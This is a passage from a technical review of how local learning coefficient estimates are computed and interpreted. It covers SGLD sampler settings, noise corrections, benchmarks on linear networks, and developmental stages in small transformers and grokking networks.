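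The empirical-loss estimate is also less vulnerable to a few bad samples than the variance estimate. When Takio and Suzuki fitted a mixture with a true λ of 1.25, one sampling run went wrong and the variance estimate rose to 4.07, whereas the empirical-loss estimate was 1.59. An extreme loss affects an average in proportion to its size, but affects a variance in proportion to the square of its size.

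These are good results for small statistical models. They don't establish that the estimator would work on checkpoints, because Takio and Suzuki sampled the full posterior. Restricting sampling to parameters near a checkpoint would bring back the pull toward the checkpoint, and if the checkpoint were on a slope, the samples would have different average positions at the two temperatures.

### Noise from mini-batches

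Evaluating a network on its whole training set at every sampling step takes a lot of compute, so Lau and colleagues reuse the mini-batch losses that SGLD computes for its gradients. A mini-batch loss is right on average, so this adds noise to the estimate but no bias. For example, if mini-batch losses have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the sampler takes a thousand independent batches, their average has an error of about 0.0006. With nβ = 1,000, the estimate is then off by about 0.6.

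Using mini-batches for the gradients is a separate approximation, and it removes the formal guarantee that the sampler draws from the right distribution. Furman and Lau found almost identical estimates with mini-batch and full-dataset gradients, but they compared the two only in networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, where doing so was computationally feasible.

The variance estimator is more sensitive to mini-batch noise. The losses vary both because the sampler moves and because each batch contains different examples, so their variance is too high even with unlimited samples. Cai corrects this by evaluating the network on several fresh batches at each sampled parameter setting. Losses at the same setting differ only because of batch noise, so Cai uses these differences to estimate the noise variance and subtracts it from the variance of the batch averages.

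Cai proves that the corrected value is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the true losses along the path the sampler took. The evaluation batches must be independent of the batches that drive the sampler, so the gradient losses can't be reused. The correction doesn't fix errors in the path itself, and sampling noise can make the corrected value negative.

Cai tested the method on the loss u², where the true λ is 0.5. The setup had nβ = 10,000, noise with a standard deviation of 0.002, and 64 evaluations at each setting:

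| Estimator | Estimate for u² |
|---|---|
| Average loss minus the true minimum, without noise | 0.53 |
| Average loss minus the lowest noisy loss | 11.0 |
| Raw variance | 6.83 |
| Corrected variance | 0.58 |

The noise adds 10,000² × 0.002² / 64 = 6.25 to the raw variance, which accounts for nearly all of its error. Most of the small remaining error in the corrected value comes from the sampler's finite steps. The estimate of 11.0 is too high because it uses the lowest observed loss as the reference. The lowest of many noisy values is usually too low, and here an error of about 0.001 adds roughly 10 to the estimate.

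The correction takes a lot of computation. In the experiment on real images described below, Cai evaluated 512 batches of 64 images at every sampling step, which is 32,768 images, more than half of the 60,000 in the training set. Evaluating the full set would have taken less than twice as much computation and left no batch noise to correct. The correction would save more computation with a larger dataset, or with fewer batches, though using fewer batches would make it less precise.

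### When estimators disagree about a trend

Cai next trained five small networks to classify MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and saved a checkpoint after each of 100 epochs. At every checkpoint, Cai ran the sampler five times with nβ = 10,000 and calculated several estimates from the same samples. Three of them subtract a different reference from the average sampled loss: the checkpoint's own loss, the lowest loss the sampler reached from that checkpoint, or the lowest loss it reached from the final checkpoint. The table gives averages over the five networks:

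| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.793 | 0.070 | 0.016 |
| Average minus checkpoint's loss | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average minus lowest sampled loss | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Average minus lowest loss from final checkpoint | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Raw variance | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Corrected variance | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

From epoch 40 to epoch 100, estimated complexity rises under the usual estimator and the corrected variance but falls under the other three estimators. Random scatter can't explain the disagreement, because the standard deviation across networks is at most 16 for every estimator at these two epochs, and the raw variance falls while the corrected variance rises in all five networks.

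The mean-based estimates disagree because they subtract different reference losses from the average sampled loss. Between epochs 40 and 100, the average sampled loss fell from about 0.095 to 0.054. The usual estimate subtracts the checkpoint's own loss, which fell further, from 0.070 to 0.016, so the gap widened and the estimate rose. When the final checkpoint is the reference, the amount subtracted is the same at every epoch. That estimate therefore falls whenever the average sampled loss falls, and it adds little information beyond the loss curve.

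The raw variance fell because batch noise fell. At epoch 40, noise made up 78% of the raw variance. Between epochs 40 and 100, the noise contribution fell by 291 while the corrected variance rose by 48. In each network, the corrected variance reached its minimum between epochs 37 and 49, then rose by between 28% and 39%.

The corrected variance may still be inaccurate because it remains sensitive to the slope and the pull. Cai repeated the measurements at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with sampling regions half, twice and four times the original width. Across these widths, the value at epoch 40 ranged from 65 to 840. The late rise was more stable, appearing in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width. But when Cai subtracted the linear effect of the gradient from the sampled losses, the rise at the original width remained in only two of the five networks. Cai therefore treats the corrected variance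 as a measure of local loss fluctuations at a chosen scale, not as an estimate of the exact LLC.

The experiment also can't show which estimator tracks learning best, because Cai didn't test whether the networks acquired a new function after epoch 40. But it shows that the choice of estimator can determine whether complexity appears to rise or fall, even with the same network, data and samples.

In the toy model of superposition, the estimated LLC jumped each time the loss fell, a pattern called "opposing staircases". The usual estimator subtracts the checkpoint's loss from the average loss nearby, so a sudden fall in the checkpoint's loss raises the estimate unless the average falls by as much. In the toy model, exact calculations independently support a higher λ for some of the solutions with lower loss. Larger networks have no such exact values, so a rise there is more convincing if it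 also appears with a variance-based estimator, because a shrinking gradient pushes the two estimates in opposite directions.

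## How much do estimates depend on the sampler and its settings?

Even a perfect sampler would give biased estimates of the LLC. Real samplers also take a limited number of steps of limited size, which adds errors large enough to create a false complexity jump or hide a real one.

### One step of SGLD

Starting from the checkpoint w*, SGLD repeats this update:

w ← w − (η/2) [nβ∇Lₘ(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η ξ

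Here ∇Lₘ is the gradient of the loss on a mini-batch of m examples, the γ term pulls the parameters towards the checkpoint, and ξ is noise drawn anew at each step, with variance 1 in each parameter.

The step size, η, controls how far each update moves the parameters and how much noise it adds. The chain length is the number of updates. Burn-in is the number of early updates the researcher discards because the sampler is still spreading out from the checkpoint. Running several chains with different noise shows how much the estimate varies.

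An update on a smaller batch takes less compute, but its gradient is noisier, and this noise adds to the noise that SGLD injects. Suppose η is 0.0001, nβ is 1,000, and the gradients of individual examples have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction. With batches of 100, the gradient noise adds 25% to the variance of each step, so the samples spread too widely. With batches of 1,000, it adds 2.5%.

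### Step size and chain length

For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues derive how far the sampler has spread after any number of steps. In a direction with curvature h, it needs roughly 1/(ηc) steps to spread out fully, where c = nβh + γ. Its final variance is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ηc/4), and the sampler diverges if ηc is above 4.

In the earlier example with curvatures of 10, 0.1 and 0.001, nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, a perfect sampler gives 1.245. SGLD with exact gradients would give these values on average:

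| Step size | After 1,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.83 | 1.22 |
| 0.0001 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 0.0003 | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| 0.0005 | Diverges | Diverges |

Small steps and short chains make the estimate too low because the sampler starts at the checkpoint, where the loss hasn't risen yet, and spreads slowly along the flattest directions. Large steps make the estimate too high because the sampler overshoots the minimum in the steepest direction and lands on the other side at too high a loss.

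The 1.21 in the second row looks accurate only because two errors cancel. The steepest direction contributes 0.67 instead of 0.50, while the flattest contributes 0.05 instead of 0.25. Running the chain longer corrects the error in the flattest direction but not the one in the steepest, so the estimate gets worse.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out that a constant step size biases SGLD even on well-behaved convex losses, and lists the size of this bias in LLC estimates as an open problem. Gradually shrinking the steps can remove the bias in theory, but the proofs require conditions that many neural networks don't meet.

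### The acceptance diagnostic

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting, and they recommend a diagnostic from an older method, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes a step from w to w′ much as SGLD does, but accepts it only with probability

min(1, p(w′) q(w′→w) / [p(w) q(w→w′)])

Here p is the target density and q(w→w′) is the probability density of proposing w′ from w. With infinitely small steps, moves in the two directions would balance and the ratio would be 1. Larger steps upset the balance, so MALA rejects more of them.

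Lau and colleagues keep every SGLD step but calculate the acceptance probability for about one step in twenty. They recommend choosing a step size that gives an average probability between 0.9 and 0.95. If the average is lower, the steps should be smaller. They recommend larger steps in that case, which contradicts their own explanation that low acceptance indicates numerical error.

The diagnostic detects steps that are too large but not chains that are too short. In the example above, a step size of 0.00001 gives an acceptance probability above 99%, yet the estimate after 1,000 steps is a third too low. Lau and colleagues therefore also inspect the loss trace, a plot of the loss at each sampling step. They warn that even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low.

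### Accuracy on linear networks

Lau and colleagues' test on linear networks, where Aoyagi's formula gives the true learning coefficient, covered six sizes of network. They used batches of 500 examples and discarded the first 90% of the steps. The last column below is √(η × steps), the distance that noise alone would move each weight:

| Parameters (approximate) | Step size | Steps | Completed runs | Movement from noise |
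|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 | 0.05 |
| 10 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 | 0.03 |
| 100 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 | 0.03 |

The estimates were accurate across the whole range, but larger networks needed smaller steps to remain stable, and fewer runs on the largest networks produced a result. Lau and colleagues attribute the differences in the number of runs to limited compute and diverging chains. If chains diverge more often on particular kinds of network, the completed runs make the method look more reliable than it is.

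The true values may also be slightly too low. Furman and Lau, who first reported this test, point out that the formula gives the global learning coefficient, but the sampler started from one randomly chosen solution, whose LLC could be higher. They expect the two values to be close but don't know whether they are equal.

### Five samplers compared

Hitchcock and Hoogland used this test to benchmark SGLD and four other samplers. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD give each parameter its own step size, SGHMC adds momentum, and SGNHT adds momentum and adjusts its friction automatically. They generated 100 problems in each of four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Each sampler ran one chain of 50,000 steps per problem, and only the last 10% of steps counted toward the estimate.

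The main measure was the relative error, (estimate − true value)/true value. Every sampler had an average relative error near zero at some step size, but for SGLD, a significant fraction of runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less between networks. This advantage was clear for networks with at least a million parameters, but less clear at 100,000.

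For tracking, the order of the estimates matters more than their size. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore measured how often two estimates were in the same order as the true values. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did better over a wider range of step sizes in the larger networks. They also ranked networks well at step sizes too small for accurate estimates, which supports the common practice of trusting relative values more than absolute ones.

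But ranking these networks is easier than ranking neighbouring checkpoints of one network. The largest class included networks with 2 to 40 layers and 500 to 3,000 units per layer, so their true values often differ greatly. Neighbouring checkpoints may differ by far less than the sampler's error.

The samplers with separate step sizes do better because one step size can't suit both steep and flat directions. In the three-direction example, the steepest direction limits the step size to 0.0004. At that size, the sampler needs about 1,250 steps to spread out along the flattest direction, but only a few along the steepest.

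RMSPropSGLD divides each parameter's step size by the recent size of its gradient, so parameters with larger gradients take smaller steps. It scales the noise to match, which keeps the target distribution the same. This technique, called preconditioning, helps most when the loss's steep and flat directions line up with individual parameters.

RMSPropSGLD's failures are also easier to detect than AdamSGLD's. When its steps are too large, the loss trace spikes and the estimates can be orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of half the parameter count. AdamSGLD degrades gradually, with no obvious sign in the loss trace. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore prefer RMSPropSGLD when the true value is unknown.

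They also tracked one attention head during the training of a four-layer transformer. RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves across step sizes than SGLD did. The true values are unknown, so this consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found that RMSPropSGLD worked better than SGLD when calibrating its sampler on a linear network with a known LLC. RMSPropSGLD's extra settings made little difference within a certain range. This calibration is convincing because the study then used the sampler on the same kind of network, but it would be weaker support for using the same settings on a language model.

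Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that linear networks contain only one class of degeneracy. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) could provide more varied test cases, since it gives an algorithm for the exact coefficient of any polynomial in two variables. These cases would be useful for testing how well samplers handle unusual shapes, but not how well they work with millions of parameters.

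### Why convergence theorems don't apply

Most proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from some point. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a linear network with M layers is a polynomial of degree 2M, so its gradient has degree 2M − 1. The gradient is therefore linear, and the assumption holds, only for a single layer, which is also the only case without degenerate solutions.

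SGLD can diverge on the loss w⁴, for example. With nβ = 1,000 and η = 0.0001, and ignoring the noise and the pull, each step changes w to w − 0.2w³. If the sampler starts at 4, it moves to −8.8, then to about 127, then to below −400,000, because each step overshoots the minimum at 0 by more than the last. Earlier mathematical work found losses for which this kind of sampler diverges at any fixed step size.

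In this example, however, the overshooting starts only when |w| exceeds 3.2, while the target distribution has a width of about 0.2, so noise would almost never carry the sampler that far. A finite chain can therefore give a good local estimate even though no theorem guarantees that it converges globally.

Chen and Murfet compare two SGLD chains with identical noise, one of which uses a simplified version of the data distribution. Under the usual assumption about gradients, they prove a bound on how far apart the chains can drift, but it holds only within a limited region. This helps explain why two estimates might agree, but it doesn't show that either chain samples from the right distribution.

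Why local sampling works is an open theoretical problem, according to Hitchcock and Hoogland. In particular, nobody knows what determines the region a chain explores in practice.

### Chains that leave the trained solution

For a billion-parameter language model, that region can be much too large. Ji and colleagues measured how far SGLD moves the weights of Pythia-1B, using a loss based on predicting closing brackets. They tested five individual components and the full model at four checkpoints, running two 160-step chains for each of the 24 combinations.

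They also defined a region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. Inside it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions is at most 0.02 nats, the loss changes by at most 0.1 nats, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and no group of weights moves by more than half its typical size.

The table shows the median distance moved, relative to the typical size of a weight, and the loss when the sampler moved the whole final model. The original loss was 1.38:

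| Settings | Distance moved | Chains ending inside the region | Loss of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, η = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, η = 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| γ = 0.012 to 0.1, nβ = 1.77 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| γ = 1,000,000, η = 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The first two rows take their pull and temperature rule from the standard software library for LLC estimation. The third has the settings that Ji and colleagues used for their SGLD measurements across all 154 checkpoints. A model that guessed uniformly among its 50,304 tokens would have a loss of 10.83, so the weights the sampler reached in the third row had lost almost everything the model had learned.

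In the first row, the loss fell instead. Pythia's training didn't specifically minimise the bracket loss, so the checkpoint isn't at a minimum of that loss, and the sampler's gradient term fine-tuned the model on the bracket data. When the loss falls, the usual estimate is negative. With γ = 100, it was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions, depending on the temperature and step size.

The noise caused most of the movement. In the chains with nβ = 1.77, the loss gradient typically contributed about a hundred-thousandth as much to each step as the noise did. A stronger pull toward the checkpoint can keep the sampler close to it, but Ji and colleagues calculate that the pull's strength, γ, would have to be about 700,000. At that strength the loss gradient is negligible, and the samples come from the prior, here Gaussian noise around the checkpoint.

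The estimate is then proportional to the trace of the Hessian, as it is with any very strong pull. It no longer measures how many directions the data constrain, and you can compute it without a sampler.

When the chains travel far from the checkpoint, the estimate can track the checkpoint's loss instead of the network's complexity. If sampling disrupts the network so badly that the average sampled loss is the same at every checkpoint, subtracting each checkpoint's own loss gives an upside-down loss curve. Ji and colleagues found nearly this pattern in their full-model estimates. Across the 154 checkpoints, the correlation between the estimates and the negative of the loss was 0.99 on both versions of the bracket task.

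The pattern was strongest early in training. The assumption that the disturbed loss is constant explained 86% and 92% of the variation in the estimates on the two tasks, but only 18% and 49% from step 2,000 onwards. The later estimates must reflect something besides the checkpoint's loss, such as the size of the weights, because a fixed amount of noise disturbs large weights relatively less. Estimates for single components also depended on more than the loss, but that doesn't mean they were local.

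These results cover one model, a narrow task and short chains, so they may not apply to every published estimate. But they show that accuracy on linear networks isn't enough to validate estimates for language models. In Lau and colleagues' test, the weights had a standard deviation of about 1, and noise could move them by at most 7% of that. In Pythia-1B, noise moved the weights by several times their typical size.

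### What to check in a published LLC curve

Dividing an LLC estimate by nβ gives the average rise in loss during sampling, so a reader can estimate how local a measurement is without access to the network. Lau and colleagues report estimates of around 1,000 for a network trained on 60,000 images of digits. At their usual temperature, nβ is about 5,450, so the loss rose by about 0.18. The trained network made almost no errors on its training data, so the sampler was exploring noticeably worse networks. Limiting the rise to 0.02 would require an nβ of 50,000, or about 670,000 examples at the same temperature setting.

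The paper should also report how far the chains moved the weights and how much the predictions changed. Moving the weights far isn't necessarily a problem, because some weights may not affect the output. But if the predictions change substantially, the estimate describes a wide region that may contain quite different functions.

The settings should be the same at every checkpoint. For their image classifiers, Lau and colleagues chose them in a single calibration run. Even fixed settings can create a false jump in the estimate. Suppose a network has 1,000 steep directions with ηc = 1, and their curvature doubles between two checkpoints. A perfect sampler would give an estimate of about 500 at both, but SGLD would give 667 and then 1,000. Reporting the acceptance probability at each checkpoint would help reveal this error.

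Running several chains at each checkpoint measures the sampling scatter, and repeating the training run tests whether a jump happens reliably. Chains can agree even when they haven't run for long enough, because if they all start at the checkpoint, their estimates can all be too low by the same amount.

More careful sampling can still fail to converge. Ji and colleagues also sampled seven components of Pythia-1B with an accept-or-reject rule, full-batch gradients and four chains per setting. Only 405 of 630 comparisons passed standard checks, which require the chains to agree and to contain enough independent samples.

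A flat loss trace is evidence that the chain has run long enough. In Ji and colleagues' SGLD measurements of single components, the loss was still rising during the final 60 steps in 90.5% of the runs they checked. Averaging over only those steps, rather than the whole chain, nearly doubled the typical estimate but hardly changed the ranking of components. Estimates from unfinished chains can therefore be useful for ranking components, but not for determining the height of a curve.

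Finally, the paper should show how its estimates change with the settings. Cai distinguishes chain length, which shouldn't affect the result once the chain is long enough, from the width of the sampling region, which sets the scale of the measurement. An estimate may legitimately change with γ or nβ. If a jump appears at only one step size or chain length, the sampler probably caused it.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) is a good example of such reporting. Carroll and colleagues compared a grid of settings, used loss traces to choose the burn-in, and ran eight chains of 4,000 steps at each checkpoint, discarding the first 2,500 steps of each chain. These settings also show why it is worth checking separately how far the chains move. With a step size of 0.00005 and a γ of only 0.01, a weight that doesn't affect the loss would move about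 0.45 because of noise, and would still be drifting when the chain ended. The estimates took roughly one hour per training run on a specialised AI chip, so repeating them with several settings is practical for small transformers.

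## Do complexity changes coincide with new abilities in small networks?

In small transformers, most rises and falls in the estimated LLC coincide with a change in behaviour or internal structure. Barez and colleagues call this the central empirical result of developmental interpretability, a research programme that studies how networks form during training. However, the LLC rises for some abilities and falls for others, and some of the rises add little information to the loss curve.

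### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two networks and estimated the LLC throughout training. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression. Each input is a list of pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden rule, y = t·x plus noise, and the network has to predict y for a further x. The weights t differ between lists, so the network has to work them out from the examples.

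To divide training into stages, the researchers smoothed the LLC curve and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They put a boundary wherever the slope was zero or close to it, so a stage is the stretch between two plateaus. They then looked for changes in behaviour and structure during each stage. For the language model, they found:

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What else changed |
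|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses each token's position; learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads form, and earlier context starts to improve predictions |
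| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing found |

The researchers used different kinds of evidence for these changes. For LM1, they compared the model's predictions with the actual frequencies of token pairs. Around the end of the stage, the predictions were only 0.3 nats worse than the best possible score. For LM2, they set the parameters that encode position to zero, which made almost no difference before step 900 but raised the loss afterwards.

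The changes in LM3 and LM4 are part of one mechanism. A first-layer head passes each token information about the token before it, and a second-layer induction head uses this to find what followed the same token earlier. The researchers measured how strongly the heads attended to the relevant positions in random sequences. These measurements show that the attention patterns formed, and the in-context learning score changed at about the same time.

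The network was still learning during LM5. The loss fell by 0.34 nats, almost as much as in LM4, so the researchers probably didn't measure whatever improved. The LLC also changed slightly more in LM5 than in LM3, where they did find a counterpart.

The regression network went through stages in which the LLC fell much further:

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What else changed |
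|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Ignores the examples and predicts the average answer, zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the final normalisation layer shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Both changes continue, and the shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
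| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | Nothing found |

Repeated LLC estimates for this network had an average standard deviation of 4.2. If the errors at the start and end of a stage are independent, the estimated change in LLC over that stage has a standard deviation of about 5.9. The rise in LR5 is within one of these standard deviations, the fall in LR3 is about two, and the fall in LR4 is more than seven. The errors are probably not fully independent, because the researchers used the same sequence of random noise at every checkpoint to smooth the curve.

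Hoogland and colleagues also repeated training with five random seeds in each setting. LM1 to LM4 appeared in every language run, though LM5 split into further stages in three of them. All five regression stages appeared in every run. The boundaries are therefore repeatable, but Hoogland and colleagues describe their interpretation of the stages as specific to the two main runs.

### When a rising LLC is a falling loss

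The usual LLC estimate can rise simply because the checkpoint's loss falls. If the average sampled loss stays the same, the rise equals nβ times the fall in the checkpoint's loss, which we can calculate from the published figures. For the language model, nβ was about 21.7, because the researchers set it from the batch size of 100 instead of the dataset size. The sampler settings listed for the regression network imply an nβ of about 67.

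| Stage | Change in LLC if only the checkpoint's loss changed | Reported change in LLC |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | +50.6 | +26.4 |
| LM2 | +26.5 | +22.5 |
| LM3 | +3.9 | −1.6 |
| LM4 | +8.7 | +8.6 |
| LM5 | +7.4 | +1.8 |
| LR1 | +21 | +21.4 |
| LR2 | +147 | +149 |
| LR3 | +5 | −12.3 |
| LR4 | +3 | −44.1 |
| LR5 | +2 | +3.6 |

In LM4, LR1 and LR2, the stages in which the language model formed induction heads and the regression network learned to use its examples, the two columns are almost the same. The LLC rose as these abilities appeared, but the rise was about equal to the drop in loss multiplied by nβ. Ji and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in Pythia-1B.

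This calculation has two weaknesses. It uses the reported test losses, which may differ slightly from the losses on the sampler's data. The match in LR1 and LR2 also depends on the choice of nβ. Hoogland and colleagues also give a general rule that would set nβ to 148 for the regression network, and with that value the match disappears. The match in LM4 doesn't depend on this choice. A variance-based estimator would be a useful check.

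The stages where the columns differ are more informative. In LR4, the regression network's own loss fell by only 0.05, but the average sampled loss fell by about 0.7, judging from the figures. The network had become much less sensitive to changes in its weights, which the loss curve alone could not have shown. In the milder cases of LM3 and LM5, the loss fell and the sampled loss also fell by about 0.25, so most of the improvement remained under the sampler's noise, unlike in LM4.

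### Why the LLC can fall

The shrinking weights could plausibly explain the fall in LR3 and LR4. A normalisation layer multiplies each number passing through it by a learned weight. If that weight goes to zero, the number no longer affects the output, and neither do some of the next layer's parameters that process it. Each parameter that becomes completely free to vary lowers λ by ½. If 64 parameters become free, λ falls by 32, even if the network still computes the same function.

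Hoogland and colleagues give similar arguments for two other changes in the network. Its token and position embeddings began to occupy fewer dimensions, and some attention heads began attending to fixed positions regardless of the input. A head that always ignores certain positions can leave parameters unused.

These arguments require the weights to become exactly zero. In practice, the weights only become small, and nobody knows how small they must be for the arguments to hold. Hoogland and colleagues therefore present the arguments as intuition and don't claim to have shown what caused the fall. They also say that existing theories of how networks develop don't account for these stages. The LLC rises in the examples of Bayesian transitions that motivated their method, and in the transitions in the toy model of superposition.

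### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

A network can also become more complex as it loses an ability. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* studies a version of the regression task in which the number of hidden rules, M, is limited. Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters, using values of M from 1 to 32,768 as well as an unlimited supply of rules. Each rule had eight weights, and each list had 16 examples.

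This task has two good solutions. The general solution is ridge regression, which works for any rule. The specialised solution memorises the M rules and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. Suppose x is a single number, the network was trained only on the rules y = 2x and y = −x, and the noise variance is 0.125, as in the experiment. After one example, x = 1 and y = 1.5, the specialised solution estimates a slope of almost exactly 2, while ridge regression estimates 1.5/1.125 = 1.33. If the true rule is y = 2x, the specialised solution is more accurate. If the true rule is a new one, y = 1.5x, more examples bring ridge regression closer to it but don't help the specialised solution.

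For intermediate values of M, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then turned towards the specialised solution. Their loss on new rules fell and later rose. Carroll and colleagues also compared the outputs of all the networks on 512 lists generated by a rule they had in common. They reduced these outputs to a few dimensions that captured much of the variation between checkpoints. One of the main dimensions corresponded to the difference between the two solutions, although the calculation included neither solution.

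They explain this by a change in the balance between loss and complexity during training. Ridge regression is simpler, so it appears first. The specialised solution has a lower loss on the training rules but must store them, which takes 8,000 numbers for 1,000 rules. As M grows, the specialised solution becomes more complex, and its advantage in loss shrinks because the training rules increasingly resemble a random sample of all possible rules. This would explain why the switch happens at intermediate values of M and why ridge regression persists at large ones.

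Carroll and colleagues report that LLC estimates for the competing solutions support this explanation, though the explanation relies on the analogy between training time and the amount of data. A rise in complexity can accompany a loss of generalisation, so someone tracking only the LLC could not tell whether the network was gaining in-context learning, as in LR2, or giving up a general method for a specialised one.

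### Grokking

Grokking reverses the order, because the network memorises its training data before it generalises. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs. They repeated the training with 100 random seeds, saved a checkpoint every 100 epochs and used the same sampler settings throughout.

The average LLC estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs increased. Although the estimate used only training data, it reflected a change that did not show in training accuracy, which had stopped changing. The same general pattern appeared when the researchers varied the modulus, hidden-layer width, learning rate and weight decay.

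Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian. Like the LLC, it peaked before the networks generalised and then fell. The two diverged only after accuracy levelled off, when the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise. The trace, an ordinary curvature measure, would therefore have been enough to detect this transition.

The late fall in the LLC is harder to interpret. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network's internal representation without changing its answers. If so, complexity changed without the network learning a new function. The fall could also be related to the removal of the memorised solution that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer. Tracking the restricted and excluded losses alongside the LLC could distinguish between these possibilities.

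Cullen and colleagues interpret the fall as a move to a generalising solution with a lower λ, but their exact formulas don't establish this order. With modulus 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the formula for the generalising solution gives λ = 1,024 × 158/2 = 80,896, close to the maximum of 81,408 (half the number of parameters). The formula for the memorising solution gives at most 27,136.

The order is the reverse of the one Cullen and colleagues propose because the formulas count different parameters. The memorising formula treats the first layer as fixed and counts only the output weights, while the generalising formula counts both layers. They note that the generalising value would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer hidden units. That value would fall below 27,136 only if the network used fewer than about 340 of its 1,024 units. The evidence that generalisation lowers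 λ therefore comes from the estimates, not the formulas.

An earlier hackathon project, which Cullen and colleagues cite, provides some independent support. Its participants compared fully trained networks that had learned modular addition with networks that had memorised a random operation, which has no rule to discover. The LLC estimates grew in proportion to the modulus for addition, but roughly with its square for the random operation, so memorisation should be the more complex solution when the modulus is large. The comparison relies partly on extrapolation, because the participants were most confident in the memorisation results for moduli up to 25, and most of their addition networks used larger moduli.

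They also found that the LLC hardly depended on how many copies of the addition mechanism a network had learned. At the largest modulus, networks had between four and seven copies, each using its own frequency, but their LLC estimates were within about 10% of each other. The participants argued that a count based on Hessian eigenvalues would either be zero or grow with the number of copies. If they are right, the Hessian count would exaggerate the complexity of a network with several mechanisms for the same function. But the LLC could also barely change when a network forms another working copy of a mechanism, so its advantage depends on whether we want to track functions or mechanisms.

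The two projects found different effects of network size. Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC increased in proportion to the width of the hidden layer, while the hackathon estimates rose more slowly than network size. The projects used different architectures and training methods, so these results don't necessarily conflict. Lakkapragada compared LLC estimates with task difficulty in polynomial regression, linear networks and autoencoders, and found that some estimates followed known scaling laws while others deviated from them. It's therefore safer to compare checkpoints from one network than to expect a given function to have a characteristic LLC.

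The hackathon participants also tracked the LLC during training, at 25 checkpoints in one network and then in a repeat run. They prevented the sampler from moving along the gradient, which reduces the bias from being on a slope. The estimates again followed the loss on unseen pairs. A useful control would be to take the same measurements in a network learning a random operation. If its LLC also peaked and fell, the fall in the addition networks could be a normal result of continued training rather than a sign of generalisation.

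### How sensitive and specific is the LLC?

In these experiments, the LLC is fairly sensitive to large changes. It changed during the main transitions in both of Hoogland and colleagues' networks and during grokking. It also rose rapidly during transitions in the toy model of superposition and in the small reinforcement-learning model studied in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. Hoogland and colleagues expect only broad changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to show in a whole network's LLC.

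They also compared the LLC with the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in the regression network. The Hessian measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. This is weaker evidence for the LLC than it appears, because they had used the LLC to define the boundaries. Two of the four, at steps 1,000 and 40,000, were also clearly visible in the loss.

A fairer comparison would use boundaries defined by behaviour, and the Hessian might do better on some of them. Its curvature measures peaked around step 20,000, in the middle of LR2. The network improved on moderately large inputs until about step 23,000, after which its predictions for extremely large inputs moved closer to zero, the answer it would give without any examples. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that these changes may mark further stages within LR2. The Hessian may therefore have detected a change that the LLC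 boundaries missed, although this single match could be a coincidence.

Their one-layer language model learned to predict token pairs, began using position and improved on common sequences at step 900, the same checkpoint as the two-layer model. But its LLC had already reached a plateau at around step 400 and appeared to fall between steps 400 and 900, whereas the two-layer model's LLC rose throughout LM1. The method successfully identified the boundary at step 900 in both models, but the direction of the LLC's change and the number of stages differed between them.

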